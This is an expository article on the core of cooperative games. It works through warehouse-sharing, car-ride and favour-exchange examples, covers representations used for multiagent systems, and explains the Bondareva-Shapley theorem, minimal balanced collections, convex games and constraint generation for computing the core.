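# The core as a stability test for coalitions of agents, and how reciprocity screens narrow the search

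## Coalitions, objections and the core

In cooperative game theory, the core is the set of outcomes in which no group of agents could do better by leaving and acting on its own. The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs. An outcome outside the core is unstable because some group could do better by leaving. Economists have used the core since the 1950s to study trade and bargaining. Researchers on multiagent systems (collections of programs or robots that act with some independence) use it to study whether a team will stay together.

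Most of game theory starts from individual players and the moves open to each of them. One drawback, as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*, is that the predictions can depend heavily on small details of who moves when. A cooperative model leaves those details out. It takes as given what each group could obtain by acting together, and uses that to work out what each agent might end up with.

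### What a coalition can secure

Let N be the set of all agents, numbered from 1 to n. A coalition is any non-empty subset S of N, including a single agent or N itself, which is called the grand coalition. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, so three agents can form seven and twenty can form more than a million.

The characteristic function, written v, assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the total worth that the members of S can secure by themselves. Take three firms that could save money by sharing a warehouse, and write v(12) for the worth of the coalition of agents 1 and 2:

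| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | v(12) = 80 |
| 1 and 3 | v(13) = 70 |
| 2 and 3 | v(23) = 60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | v(123) = 120 |

In this example, two coalitions with no member in common never lose by merging. When agent 3 joins agents 1 and 2, the total rises from 80 to 120. This property is called superadditivity, and it means that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T do not overlap. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, treat it as the fundamental economic property of a characteristic function. Superadditivity can fail, though. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* mentions that it may fail in matching models, where agents of different ability team up to produce something.

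One number per coalition is enough only if the members can split the total any way they like. This is the assumption of transferable utility, and money is the usual picture of it: a dollar that leaves one agent's pocket is worth exactly a dollar in another's. Where agents cannot compensate each other like this, utility is non-transferable, and a total means nothing. The characteristic function then has to give each coalition a set V(S) of payoff vectors, each of which lists one payoff for every member of S. Transferable utility is the special case

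V(S) = {x : the sum of xᵢ over the members i of S is at most v(S)}.

Cooperative game theory can do without the assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the field, adopted it because it made calculation far easier. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, Shubik (1992) recalls that economists of the 1950s thought it made the theory virtually useless to them.

"Secure by themselves" also needs care, because what a coalition gets may depend on what the outsiders do. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, separates two readings. On the first, a coalition can secure a payoff vector if it has a single joint plan that gives its members at least that much whatever the outsiders do. On the second, it needs only an adequate reply to each thing the outsiders might do, and the replies can differ. Aumann gives a three-player game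 in which a pair can secure zero for each member on the second reading but not on the first. The definitions that follow work with either reading, once v or V is fixed.

### Blocking

An allocation x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists what each agent gets. It is feasible if the grand coalition can deliver it. With transferable utility, this means that the payoffs add up to at most v(N). Without transfers, it means that x belongs to V(N).

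A coalition S blocks x if it can bring about, by itself, another result that all its members strictly prefer. In symbols, there is some y in V(S) with yᵢ > xᵢ for every i in S. With transferable utility, S blocks x exactly when v(S) > x(S), where v(S) is the coalition's worth and x(S) is the total its members get under x. If v(S) is larger, the members can split the difference equally and all gain. Otherwise, no division of v(S) could make them all better off.

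The core is the set of feasible allocations that no coalition blocks. With transferable utility:

C(v) = {x : x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S}.

Payoffs in a core allocation sum to exactly v(N), because a larger total is infeasible and the grand coalition would itself block a smaller one. Without transfers, the core is the set of x in V(N) for which no coalition S has a y in V(S) with yᵢ > xᵢ for every i in S.

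The allocation (50, 40, 30) divides all 120 among the three firms. Firms 1 and 2 together get 90 and could make 80 on their own, firms 1 and 3 get 80 and could make 70, and firms 2 and 3 get 70 and could make 60. No firm can make anything alone. So no coalition blocks the allocation, and it is in the core.

The allocation (70, 40, 10) also totals 120, but agents 2 and 3 together get only 50 and could get 60 by themselves. They could leave and split the 60 into 45 and 15, giving each 5 more. That one objection puts (70, 40, 10) outside the core, even if agent 1 is content with it.

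The size of the core depends on how much the smaller coalitions could make on their own. Shapley and Shubik show this with four games in which three players together are worth 3 and a lone player is worth 0. If each pair is worth 0, every division of the 3 that leaves no one below zero is in the core. If each pair is worth 1, the core is a large hexagon inside the triangle of possible divisions. At 2 per pair, the core is the single point (1, 1, 1). At 3 it is empty, because under any division some pair gets less than the 3 it could make alone. The warehouse firms' core contains many allocations, but it would shrink to one if each pair were worth 10 more. Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, gives that example, with the same total of 120 and pairs worth 90, 80 and 70. The only allocation in its core is (50, 40, 30).

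### The strict core

Blocking, as defined so far, requires every member of the objecting coalition to gain. A stricter test also lets a coalition object when at least one member gains and none loses. The outcomes that pass this test make up the strict core. In symbols, x is in the strict core if it is feasible and no coalition S has a y in V(S) with yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i in S and yᵢ > xᵢ for at least one.

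Ray notes that the two cores are the same when utility is transferable. The member who gains can pass a little of the gain to each of the others, making everyone in the coalition strictly better off.

Without transfers, the strict core can be empty even when the core is not. Suppose agent 2 has a car with one free seat, and agents 1 and 3 both want a lift. A shared trip is worth 1 to the driver and 1 to the passenger, anything else is worth 0, and nobody can pay anybody. If agent 1 gets the seat, agent 3 would like to replace agent 1, but agent 2 gains nothing from the switch, so agents 2 and 3 do not block. The same reasoning applies if agent 3 gets the seat, so both trips are in the core. The strict core is empty. Neither trip belongs to it, because replacing the passenger makes the new passenger better off and leaves the driver no worse off.

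If the agents can pay each other, the outcome changes again. The passenger left behind can offer agent 2 a small sum, and the other passenger can offer more. The only allocation that no coalition blocks gives agent 2 the whole worth of the trip, 2, and the passengers nothing.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) studied people who bargain without fixed prices. He called a contract a settlement if the parties could not all agree to change it. A final settlement also had to withstand recontracting, in which someone drops a partner without that partner's consent and deals with somebody else. His example is an auctioneer, whose bargain with the last bidder holds only until a higher bid comes in.

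For two people, such as Robinson Crusoe buying labour from Friday, Edgeworth drew the contract curve, the line of contracts from which no small change helps both. Shapley and Shubik describe his solution as the efficient outcomes that neither trader could improve on by refusing to trade. Two traders can form only three coalitions, each trader alone and the two together, so his solution is the core.

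The modern definition of the core was developed at Princeton in the early 1950s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed a different solution, the stable set. One allocation dominates another if some coalition prefers it and can secure its own part of it. In a stable set, no allocation dominates another, and every allocation outside the set is dominated by one inside it. D. B. Gillies studied stable sets, and what they have in common, in his 1953 thesis. Shubik, then a student there, believes Lloyd Shapley gave the undominated allocations the name "core". Shubik, the one person in the group "who was meant to know some economics", noticed that Edgeworth had described the same idea earlier.

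Credit for the core is still disputed. Aumann names Gillies as the first to define it explicitly. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, quotes a later paper in which Aumann traces the core as an independent solution to lectures Shapley gave in the autumn of 1953. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was the first to define it as a solution, in 1955. Part of the disagreement is probably about whether the invention was writing down the set or proposing it as a solution in its own right. According to Shubik, the group came to see it as a separate solution only gradually, some time between 1952 and 1959.

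Gillies assumed transferable utility. In a 1961 paper, Aumann dropped this assumption and replaced the number v(S) with a set of payoff vectors, which gives the second definition of the core above.

### Cutting candidates and cutting objectors

Shubik also remembers a walk through New York on which he suggested to the economist Herbert Scarf that the core could be seen as "a combinatoric test for stability". The test has two inputs. One is the set of candidate outcomes, and the other is the list of coalitions whose objections one tries against each candidate. Call the candidates A and the list of coalitions F, and let

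C(A, F) = {x in A : no coalition in F blocks x}.

Let C(A, F) be the set of allocations in A to which no coalition in F has an objection. If A contains every feasible allocation and F every coalition, C(A, F) is the core. Shrinking A or F saves work, but a smaller A can leave out core allocations, and a smaller F can let in allocations to which an unchecked coalition would object.

Shrinking A can lose stable outcomes. Suppose the three firms consider only an equal split. The allocation (40, 40, 40) is in the core, since every pair gets 80 and no pair is worth more than that, but the search misses (50, 40, 30), which is also in the core. In general, if A′ is a subset of A, then C(A′, F) = C(A, F) ∩ A′, so shrinking A never makes an unstable outcome count as stable. A reciprocity rule shrinks A in this way by discarding agreements that leave some contributor with nothing in return.

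Shrinking F to a shorter list F′ can let unstable outcomes through. For example, (70, 40, 10) passes if the firms never check what agents 2 and 3 could do as a pair. C(A, F′) always contains C(A, F) and may be much larger.

Either cut can also be lossless, leaving the answer unchanged. The firms can ignore any allocation that distributes less than 120 in total or gives some agent less than zero, because the grand coalition would block the first and the agent concerned would block the second. The remaining allocations are called imputations. Ray proves that one can also ignore every objection that a smaller group within the objecting coalition would object to in turn. Suppose T objects to x with a plan z, and a smaller group W within T objects to z. W's objection gives its members more than z does, and z already gives them more than x does, so W could have objected to x directly.

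Narrowing the search is harder when the same set supplies both the allocations being tested and the objections to them. In much of the literature, as Airiau notes, an objection must also be an imputation. Agents 2 and 3 then object to (70, 40, 10) with the full allocation (60, 45, 15), although they can guarantee only their own combined 60. Removing allocations from the set can therefore remove objections too. In the extreme case where (70, 40, 10) is the only allocation left, it passes because no objections remain.

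Aumann worked out when two standard restrictions pose this danger. The first removes outcomes that give any agent less than it could guarantee itself alone, and the second removes outcomes when another feasible outcome is better for everyone. He proved that the core is the same under either restriction, both or neither, provided the set of feasible payoffs has flat faces, as it always does when the underlying game is finite. The theorem fails when the set is curved. In his counterexample, agents 1 and 3 can object to the outcome (0, 1, 0) by proposing (½, ½, ½), but the second restriction removes every outcome they could use to object. So (0, 1, 0) is counted as stable, even though the two agents could do better by leaving.

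## Describing the agents as a game

Before testing an outcome for stability, the analyst has to write down what each coalition could do. The warehouse example included this information in its table of savings. With real agents, the analyst has to choose whether to describe their options as money, goals or actions. This choice determines what information the analyst needs, and it can change which outcomes are in the core.

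### A number for each coalition

Each added agent roughly doubles the length of a table of the characteristic function v. Wooldridge and Dunne, in *On the Representation and Complexity of Cooperative Games*, call such a table utterly infeasible in practice and review several shorter ways of writing it. One is a graph that gives each pair of agents a weight. A coalition's worth is then the sum of the weights between its members, so twenty agents need 190 numbers instead of more than a million. But many games cannot be written this way. The warehouse pairs are worth 80, 70 and 60, so a graph would make the three firms together worth 210, but they are worth 120.

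Another method is to list rules, each of which names some agents and a value. A coalition's value is the sum of the values of every rule whose agents it contains. Four rules describe the warehouse game: 80 for firms 1 and 2, 70 for firms 1 and 3, 60 for firms 2 and 3, and −90 for all three. Rules can describe any game, but some games need a long list.

The analyst needs a source for the coalition values, however they are written down, and the values make sense as totals only if the agents can divide them. Firms can divide a saving, but a program that needs access to a file either gets it or does not.

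### Goals instead of numbers

In 2004, Wooldridge and Dunne published a study of qualitative coalitional games, which replace numerical payoffs with goals. Each agent i has a set Gᵢ of goals and is equally satisfied whichever of them are achieved, as long as at least one is. The characteristic function gives each coalition S a list V(S) of choices, where a choice is a set of goals that S can bring about together.

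*Temporal Qualitative Coalitional Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2006) gives a small example. Agent 1 wants g₁ or g₄, and agent 2 wants g₂ or g₃. A coalition whose only choice is {g₁, g₂} can satisfy both agents. Another coalition can choose {g₂, g₃} or {g₁}, so it can satisfy either agent but not both. V(S) therefore has to list whole sets of goals. A plain list of achievable goals would make the second coalition look stronger, since it can achieve three goals and the first only two.

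The definition does not require a larger coalition to have every choice that a smaller one has. One reason, given by Ågotnes and colleagues, is that competition law may forbid some coalitions. Two small firms might be allowed to pool their deliveries even if three doing so would count as a cartel.

The table still has an entry for every coalition, but each entry is now a list of sets of goals. Wooldridge and Dunne often shorten the table with a logical formula that is true of a coalition and a set of goals exactly when the coalition can achieve that set. One way they derive the entries is from a coalitional resource game, in which each agent owns certain amounts of resources and each goal uses some up. A coalition can achieve any set of goals that its pooled resources cover.

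Every resource game has an equivalent qualitative game, whose description is at most the square of the original's length. Some qualitative games, however, have no equivalent resource game. For instance, a resource game cannot express competition law, which can take options away from agents that combine, because pooling resources never removes an option.

### Actions and their costs

Neither kind of table shows what the individual agents do, whereas a cooperative Boolean game starts from their actions. In *Cooperative Boolean Games* (Dunne, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2008), each agent controls some variables that can be true or false. Making a variable true means performing an action, which has a cost, and leaving it false means not performing it, which has none. Each agent has one goal, a logical formula that can refer to any agent's actions and can require that some of them not happen.

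Let μ be the total cost of all the actions in the game, and let cᵢ(ξ) be the cost of those that agent i performs in outcome ξ. The utility of agent i is

uᵢ(ξ) = 1 + μ − cᵢ(ξ) if ξ achieves i's goal, and uᵢ(ξ) = −cᵢ(ξ) if it does not.

The bonus of 1 + μ is greater than any cost an agent could incur. An agent therefore prefers any outcome that achieves its goal to any that doesn't, and prefers the lower-cost outcome when both achieve the goal or both miss it. The utilities only represent this ranking. The size of the bonus is otherwise arbitrary, so adding two agents' utilities together or treating them as money would give it a meaning it does not have.

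In one of the paper's examples, two agents can each go to a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert. Bach has a cost of 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and Stravinsky has a cost of 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, so μ is 6. Suppose both want to meet. If they meet at the Stravinsky concert, agent 1 gets 7 − 1 = 6 and agent 2 gets 7 − 2 = 5. Agent 1 prefers to meet at Stravinsky and agent 2 at Bach, but neither wants to go alone, so the core contains both outcomes.

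The analyst now needs a list of actions, with their owners and costs, and one formula per agent. The analyst doesn't have to fill in a table of coalitions, although finding the core can still take a great deal of computation. Sauro, van der Torre and Villata argue in *Dependency in Cooperative Boolean Games* that this is also the information people tend to have. In a market for computing resources, participants announce the goals they want achieved and the costs of the resources they offer, but generally not their private utilities.

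### Commitments that fit together

Luigi Sauro's 2005 thesis at the University of Turin describes agents by a power structure, a list of which groups of agents can achieve which goals and which commitments are compatible. A commitment is a group together with the goal or goals it undertakes to achieve. An agreement, which Sauro calls a Power Frame, is a set of compatible commitments that the agents might accept together.

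The driver with one free seat shows why compatibility matters. Agent 2 can commit to driving agent 1 or to driving agent 3, but not to both in the same agreement. A qualitative coalitional game can also express this, by leaving the pair of goals out of V(S), but its entries do not record which members of S achieve which goal. A power structure does, and checking whether an agent who gives something also gets something back requires that record.

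A power structure does not include costs. Sauro and colleagues note that Sauro's criteria for admissible coalitions are purely qualitative, so they do not carry over directly to the solutions game theorists use. To check whether an agreement is in the core, the analyst also has to specify how the agents rank the possible outcomes.

| Description | What the analyst supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
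| Characteristic function v | A worth for every coalition | Who does what |
| Qualitative coalitional game | Each agent's goals, and the sets of goals each coalition can achieve | Costs, and who does what |
| Cooperative Boolean game | Each agent's actions, their costs, and its goal | Partly achieved goals |
| Power structure | Which groups can achieve which goals, and which commitments are compatible | Costs |

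### What the outsiders do

Suppose an agent controls p and has the goal "p and not q". Dunne and colleagues point out that performing p does not guarantee this goal, because the agent who controls q could perform q. A complete list of actions therefore does not determine what a coalition can get by leaving. The analyst also has to decide what the coalition may assume about how everyone else will act.

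Aumann's two readings of "secure" are two possible answers. The first, a single plan that works whatever the outsiders do, is called alpha-effectivity, and the second, a reply to each thing they might do, is called beta-effectivity. The difference is in the order of the quantifiers. Write σ_S for the joint plan of a coalition S and σ_−S for the actions of everyone else:

- alpha: there is a σ_S such that, for every σ_−S, the result follows;
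- beta: for every σ_−S, there is a σ_S such that the result follows.

A third assumption is that the outsiders keep their actions the same. S then blocks an outcome if its members can all gain by changing their own actions. An outcome that no coalition blocks is a strong Nash equilibrium. (An ordinary Nash equilibrium only has to survive changes by one agent at a time.) Dunne and colleagues use this assumption to define the core of a Boolean game.

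Objecting is hardest for a coalition under alpha-effectivity, easier under beta-effectivity, and easiest when outsiders keep their current strategies. A single plan that works whatever the outsiders do, as alpha requires, also gives the coalition a plan for each thing they might do, which is all beta requires. Those plans include one for what the outsiders are doing now. So every strong Nash equilibrium is in the core under beta-effectivity, and every outcome in that core is also in the core under alpha-effectivity.

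These definitions can give very different cores. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Neither has a choice that is sure to win, so under alpha-effectivity nobody can object and all four outcomes are in the core. Under beta-effectivity the core is empty, because whichever side the other agent shows, the loser has a reply that wins. The core is also empty if outsiders keep their choices unchanged, since the loser can win by turning its own coin over.

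*Effectivity functions and efficient coalitions in Boolean games* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang, 2012) defines the core with alpha-effectivity and remarks that it is equivalent to strong Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies is a counterexample to this equivalence. The paper's main result about this core is that it is never empty in a Boolean game without costs, and this result does not depend on the remark.

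The proof uses "efficient coalitions", which have a joint plan that achieves every member's goal whatever the others do. An outcome is in the core exactly when it satisfies at least one member of every efficient coalition. The proof constructs such an outcome by choosing efficient coalitions with no members in common until no more can be added, then having each carry out its plan. Any other efficient coalition must share a member with one of those chosen. That member has already achieved its goal, so it will not join an objection.

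Without costs, though, the core includes some odd outcomes. In the paper's kidney exchange example, five patients each bring a willing donor. Donor 1's kidney suits patient 1, donor 2's suits patient 4, and donor 4's suits patient 2. Suppose donor 1 gives to patient 1 and donor 4 gives to patient 2, but donor 2 gives nothing. Pair 4 has given up a kidney and received none. It cannot get one alone, and pair 2 has no reason to join it in objecting, so the outcome is in the core.

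### An exchange of favours

A game with two agents and two actions is enough to show how much depends on the outsiders. Each agent can do the other a favour at a cost of 1, and each has the other's favour as its goal. In the notation of Boolean games, agent 1 controls a, agent 2 controls b, agent 1's goal is b and agent 2's goal is a. The total cost μ is 2, so an agent whose goal is achieved gets 3 minus its own cost. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

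| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 helps** | (2, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| **Agent 1 does nothing** | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |

Suppose first that agreements are binding and coalitions object under alpha-effectivity. By doing nothing, an agent is sure of at least 0. It cannot be sure of more, because the other agent may do nothing as well. Now take the four outcomes in turn:

- If only one agent helps, it gets −1 and objects alone, since it can secure 0.
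- If neither helps, the pair objects, because helping each other gives both of them 2.
- If both help, neither can secure more than 0 alone, and no other outcome gives both more than 2.

Mutual help is therefore the only outcome in the core. Beta-effectivity gives the same result here, since an agent has no good reply to a partner who does nothing.

Mutual help is no longer stable if one agent can change its action while the other carries on unchanged. Either agent can then stop helping and still receive the other's favour, which raises its payoff from 2 to 3. The other three outcomes are still unstable, because a lone helper gains by stopping and a pair doing nothing gains by helping each other. The game therefore has no strong Nash equilibrium, and this version of the core is empty.

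Sauro and colleagues draw the same contrast from a similar game, which they present as a Prisoner's Dilemma. They print "a or b" as the goal of both agents, but this goal does not produce their payoff table. An agent who helped alone would achieve its own goal and get a positive payoff, but the table lists −1.

The core also depends on whether helping has a cost. If the exchange is described as a qualitative coalitional game, each agent has a goal and helping has no cost. Doing nothing is still unstable, but the core now contains both one-sided favours as well as mutual help. A one-sided favour is stable because the helper saves nothing by stopping and its partner is already satisfied.

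### Choosing what a coalition may assume

When two agents exchange favours, the right test depends on whether they can enforce a contract. If they can, neither can take a favour without returning it. An agent can refuse to sign, but then the other owes it nothing. Alpha-effectivity fits this case because it does not let a departing agent count on help from those it leaves. If the agents cannot enforce a contract, either can break its promise to help while the other keeps its own, so the right test is strong Nash equilibrium. Beta-effectivity suits a coalition that can see what the outsiders do before it acts.

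Alpha-effectivity can be too pessimistic, because a coalition must plan for threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose agent 1 can do a chore for agent 2, and agent 2 can break agent 1's window. Either action lowers the actor's payoff by 1. Agent 1 wants its window intact and agent 2 wants the chore done. If agent 1 does the chore and the window stays whole, the payoffs are (2, 3). Agent 1 would like to stop, but agent 2 could then break the window and leave it with 0, so the arrangement is in the core. But agent 2 would gain nothing by breaking the window. If agent 2 leaves the window alone, agent 1 can stop doing the chore and get 3.

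The exchange of favours shows a different weakness in strong Nash equilibrium. The pair objects to doing nothing by proposing to help each other. But if agreements are unenforceable, neither agent would keep to that plan, so it is strange to count it as an objection. Sauro and colleagues suggest a less restrictive test, coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which accepts an objection only if no smaller group inside the coalition would break away from it. Doing nothing passes that test. Gutierrez, Kraus and colleagues (2021) face the same issue of credible deviations in concurrent games, where agents choose their moves simultaneously, and study several variants of the core.

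## Testing an allocation and computing the core

When utility is transferable, the analyst tests an allocation by checking that the payoffs add up to v(N) and then comparing each smaller coalition's total payoff x(S) with its worth v(S). If any x(S) is less than v(S), the test can stop, because S blocks the allocation.

Confirming that an allocation is stable requires making all 2ⁿ − 2 comparisons, which is six for three firms, but the test can stop as soon as one comparison fails.

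The shortfall of a coalition S, v(S) − x(S), measures how badly it fails and is the total its members could gain by leaving. When the three warehouse firms divide their 120 as (70, 40, 10), firms 2 and 3 have a shortfall of 60 − 50 = 10.

### The core as a linear programme

Testing allocations one by one is no way to find a stable one, because there are infinitely many ways to divide 120. A linear programme does the job instead. It finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression, such as a total payment, subject to linear inequalities. Here the programme is:

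minimise x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than N.

Let m be the lowest total payment at which no smaller coalition has a reason to leave. If m is greater than v(N), the grand coalition does not produce enough to cover these payments, so the core is empty. If m is at most v(N), the core contains at least one allocation. We can find one by starting with payments that attain this minimum, then distributing the remaining v(N) − m in any way that doesn't reduce anyone's payment.

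For the warehouse firms, the inequalities for the three pairs are

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 80, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 70, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 60.

Each payoff appears twice, so adding the three inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 210, and the total must be at least 105. The payments (45, 35, 25) satisfy all three with equality and add up to 105, so m = 105. The firms have 120, which leaves 15. Giving each firm 5 more produces (50, 40, 30), the stable allocation from the first section.

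The same inequalities describe the whole core. Because the payoffs total 120, firms 2 and 3 get at least 60 exactly when firm 1 gets at most 60. In the same way, firm 2 can get at most 50 and firm 3 at most 40. These three limits add up to 150, so the firms cannot all reach them at once. If two firms get their maximum, the third gets what is left, and this gives the three corners of the core:

- (60, 50, 10), where firms 1 and 2 get their maximum;
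- (60, 20, 40), where firms 1 and 3 do;
- (30, 50, 40), where firms 2 and 3 do.

The core is the triangle with these corners, including its edges and interior. Stability alone still allows a wide range of payoffs, from 30 to 60 for firm 1, 20 to 50 for firm 2 and 10 to 40 for firm 3.

### The Bondareva-Shapley theorem

Adding the three inequalities and halving the result proved that no total below 105 would do. The same argument works for any number of agents. Choose a non-negative weight λ_S for each smaller coalition, so that for each agent the weights of the coalitions containing it sum to 1. These are balanced weights. Multiply each inequality x(S) ≥ v(S) by its weight and add them all up. Each agent's payoff then appears with a total weight of 1, so

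x(N) = Σ λ_S x(S) ≥ Σ λ_S v(S).

Every set of balanced weights therefore gives a lower bound on m. Finding the highest of these bounds is a linear programme too, known as the dual of the first:

maximise Σ λ_S v(S), subject to Σ λ_S = 1 over the coalitions containing i, for each agent i, and λ_S ≥ 0.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programmes have the same optimal value as long as the first one has a solution. It does have one. Large enough payments satisfy every inequality, and the total can never fall below the sum of what the agents could make alone. So the highest lower bound is exactly m, and comparing m with v(N) gives the theorem:

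The core is non-empty exactly when Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every set of balanced weights.

Olga Bondareva published this result in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley found it independently. A game that meets the condition is called balanced.

The weights can be pictured as shares of a year. Suppose each pair of warehouse firms works together for half the year. Every firm is then busy all year, spending six months with each partner, and the three pairs save ½(80 + 70 + 60) = 105. All three firms working together all year save more, 120. The core would be empty if some part-time arrangement like this beat the grand coalition. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (Laplace Mermoud and Popoli, 2024) similarly states that the core is non-empty when no weighted collection of coalitions is more efficient than the grand coalition.

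A single set of weights can prove that a core is empty. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives estimated profits for four companies considering working together. All four together would make 100, but companies 2, 3 and 4 would make 88 without company 1, which would make 32 alone. If those two coalitions each get a weight of 1, their weighted profits sum to 120, so no division of the 100 is stable and there is no need to check the other twelve coalitions.

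### Minimal balanced collections

There are infinitely many sets of balanced weights, so the theorem's inequality cannot be checked for each one. Ray explains how to reduce the list to a finite one. Call a collection of coalitions balanced if some set of balanced weights is positive on exactly those coalitions. A balanced collection is minimal if it contains no smaller balanced collection. Each minimal collection has only one possible set of weights and at most n members. Every other set of balanced weights is an average of the weights for minimal collections, so if the inequality holds for those, it holds for all balanced weights.

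For three agents there are six minimal balanced collections:

- the grand coalition by itself, which gives the trivial inequality v(N) ≤ v(N);
- the three agents separately, with a weight of 1 each;
- one agent and the pair formed by the other two, with a weight of 1 each (three collections);
- the three pairs, with a weight of ½ each.

The weights can be unequal. *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* (Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2025) gives an example with four agents in which the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} each have weight ⅓ and {2, 3, 4} has weight ⅔.

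To generate the collections, they programmed a method that Bezalel Peleg published in 1965, which builds the collections for n + 1 agents from those for n. For example, with two agents, mixing the collections {12} and {1, 2} in equal parts gives the coalitions 12, 1 and 2 a weight of ½ each. Adding agent 3 to coalitions 1 and 2 then produces the three pairs 12, 13 and 23.

The number of collections grows extremely fast:

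| Agents | Smaller coalitions (2ⁿ − 2) | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 62 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 126 | 132,422,036 |

These counts include the collection that contains only the grand coalition. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) gets the same totals for up to six agents by counting the collections of each size separately. With six agents, there are 1, 31, 180, 1,910, 18,780 and 179,312 collections of one to six coalitions, respectively.

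Nobody has an exact count for eight agents. Bludov and Zuev prove that the number for n agents approaches 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! as n grows, but slowly. At seven agents, the formula still gives about thirteen times the true figure. Their explicit bounds for eight agents put the number between 3.6 billion and 7.1 trillion.

The list of inequalities cannot be shortened for games in general. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020) note in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness* that, for each minimal collection except the grand coalition, some game violates that collection's inequality and satisfies all the others. A test that left out any of these inequalities would therefore classify some empty core as non-empty.

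Knowing a game's properties can shorten this list. Ray points out that in a superadditive game, one can skip every minimal collection that contains two coalitions with no member in common. For three agents, this leaves only the collection of the three pairs, so the warehouse firms need to check only ½(80 + 70 + 60) ≤ 120. If a coalition's worth depends only on its size, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition is worth more per member than the grand coalition. Checking this takes n − 1 comparisons, and if the core is non-empty, it contains the equal split.

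Laplace Mermoud and colleagues show that the full list of minimal collections can be used to test a particular game if the game is small. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013), a survey, had said that nobody could reasonably use the theorem this way. The minimal collections depend only on the number of agents, so a computer has to generate them only once. This took about four minutes for six agents and 63 hours for seven. With the six-agent list stored, the computer tested 5,000 random games in 0.96 seconds, compared with 24.85 seconds for a standard linear-programming routine. All of those games had a non-empty core, which is the slowest case for the list because the test can stop as soon as an inequality fails.

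No list exists for eight or more agents, and the survey's conclusion still holds there. The linear programme is also much smaller. With seven agents, it has seven unknown payoffs and 126 inequalities, while the list has more than 132 million inequalities. In their own calculations, Garcia-Segador and colleagues therefore add n unknown payoffs and require them to form a core allocation, instead of requiring the game to satisfy every inequality on the list. This requirement is equivalent, and it also produces an allocation.

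### Convex games

In one class of games, finding a core allocation takes no linear programme at all. A game is convex if, for any two coalitions S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Equivalently, an agent adds at least as much to a coalition as to any smaller one inside it. This condition is stronger than superadditivity, which covers only the case where S and T have no members in common.

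Suppose the agents join a coalition one at a time, in any order, and each receives its marginal contribution, the amount by which it raises the coalition's worth. In a convex game, the resulting payments are always in the core. They add up to v(N) because the increases together make up the worth of the grand coalition.

No smaller coalition S blocks these allocations. When each member of S joined, the group already included all the earlier members of S and perhaps other agents. By convexity, the member added at least as much to that group as it would have added to the earlier members of S alone. The amounts the members would have added to S alone, in that order, sum to v(S). Since each member receives what it added to the larger group, the members of S together get at least v(S).

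The warehouse game is not convex. Firms 1 and 2 are worth 80 together, and firms 1 and 3 are worth 70. Convexity would require the value of all three firms plus the value of firm 1 alone to be at least 150, but it is only 120 + 0. If the firms join in the order 1, 2, 3, their marginal contributions are (0, 80, 40). Firms 1 and 3 would get 40 in total but could make 70 on their own, so they block this allocation. The other five orders also give allocations outside the core, because the first firm to join always gets nothing and every core allocation gives each firm at least 10.

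Yet the core of this game is a whole triangle of allocations. Convexity guarantees a core allocation but is not necessary for one. If the three firms together were worth 150 instead of 120, the game would be convex, and the same order would give (0, 80, 70), which no coalition blocks.

The marginal contributions still help locate core allocations in the original game. Their average over all six orders, the Shapley value, is (45, 40, 35), and it is in the core. This is not guaranteed in a game that isn't convex. In every game, however, each core allocation is a weighted average of the marginal-contribution vectors, according to the 2013 survey.

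In the symmetric three-agent games that Shapley and Shubik used, the core shrinks as the pairs become worth more. Grabisch and Sudhölter show that these games stop being convex once each pair is worth more than half of what all three agents are worth together. When each pair is worth more than nothing but less than half the total, the core has six corners, one for each order in which the agents can join. At half, these merge into three. Above half, the core remains a triangle until it shrinks to a single point when each pair is worth two thirds of the total.

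Convexity saves the most work when the analyst can prove it from the structure of the problem, because checking it from a table of worths means comparing a great many pairs of coalitions. Ray, for example, proves that the game is convex when agents pool money for a public good that benefits everyone in the coalition. The analyst can then put the agents in any order and compute a core allocation from just n coalition worths.

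### Adding coalitions as they object

Without a shortcut like convexity, the linear programme has an inequality for every coalition. Most of them usually make no difference to the answer, but the analyst does not know in advance which ones matter. Constraint generation finds the important ones along the way:

1. Start with a short list of coalitions, such as the single agents.
2. Find a division of v(N) that gives every coalition on the list at least its worth. If there is none, stop. The core is empty, because adding more coalitions can only make the conditions stricter.
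3. Search all the coalitions for the one with the largest shortfall.
4. If no coalition has a shortfall, stop. The allocation is in the core. Otherwise, add the coalition from step 3 to the list and go back to step 2.

The procedure always ends, since each coalition can join the list only once.

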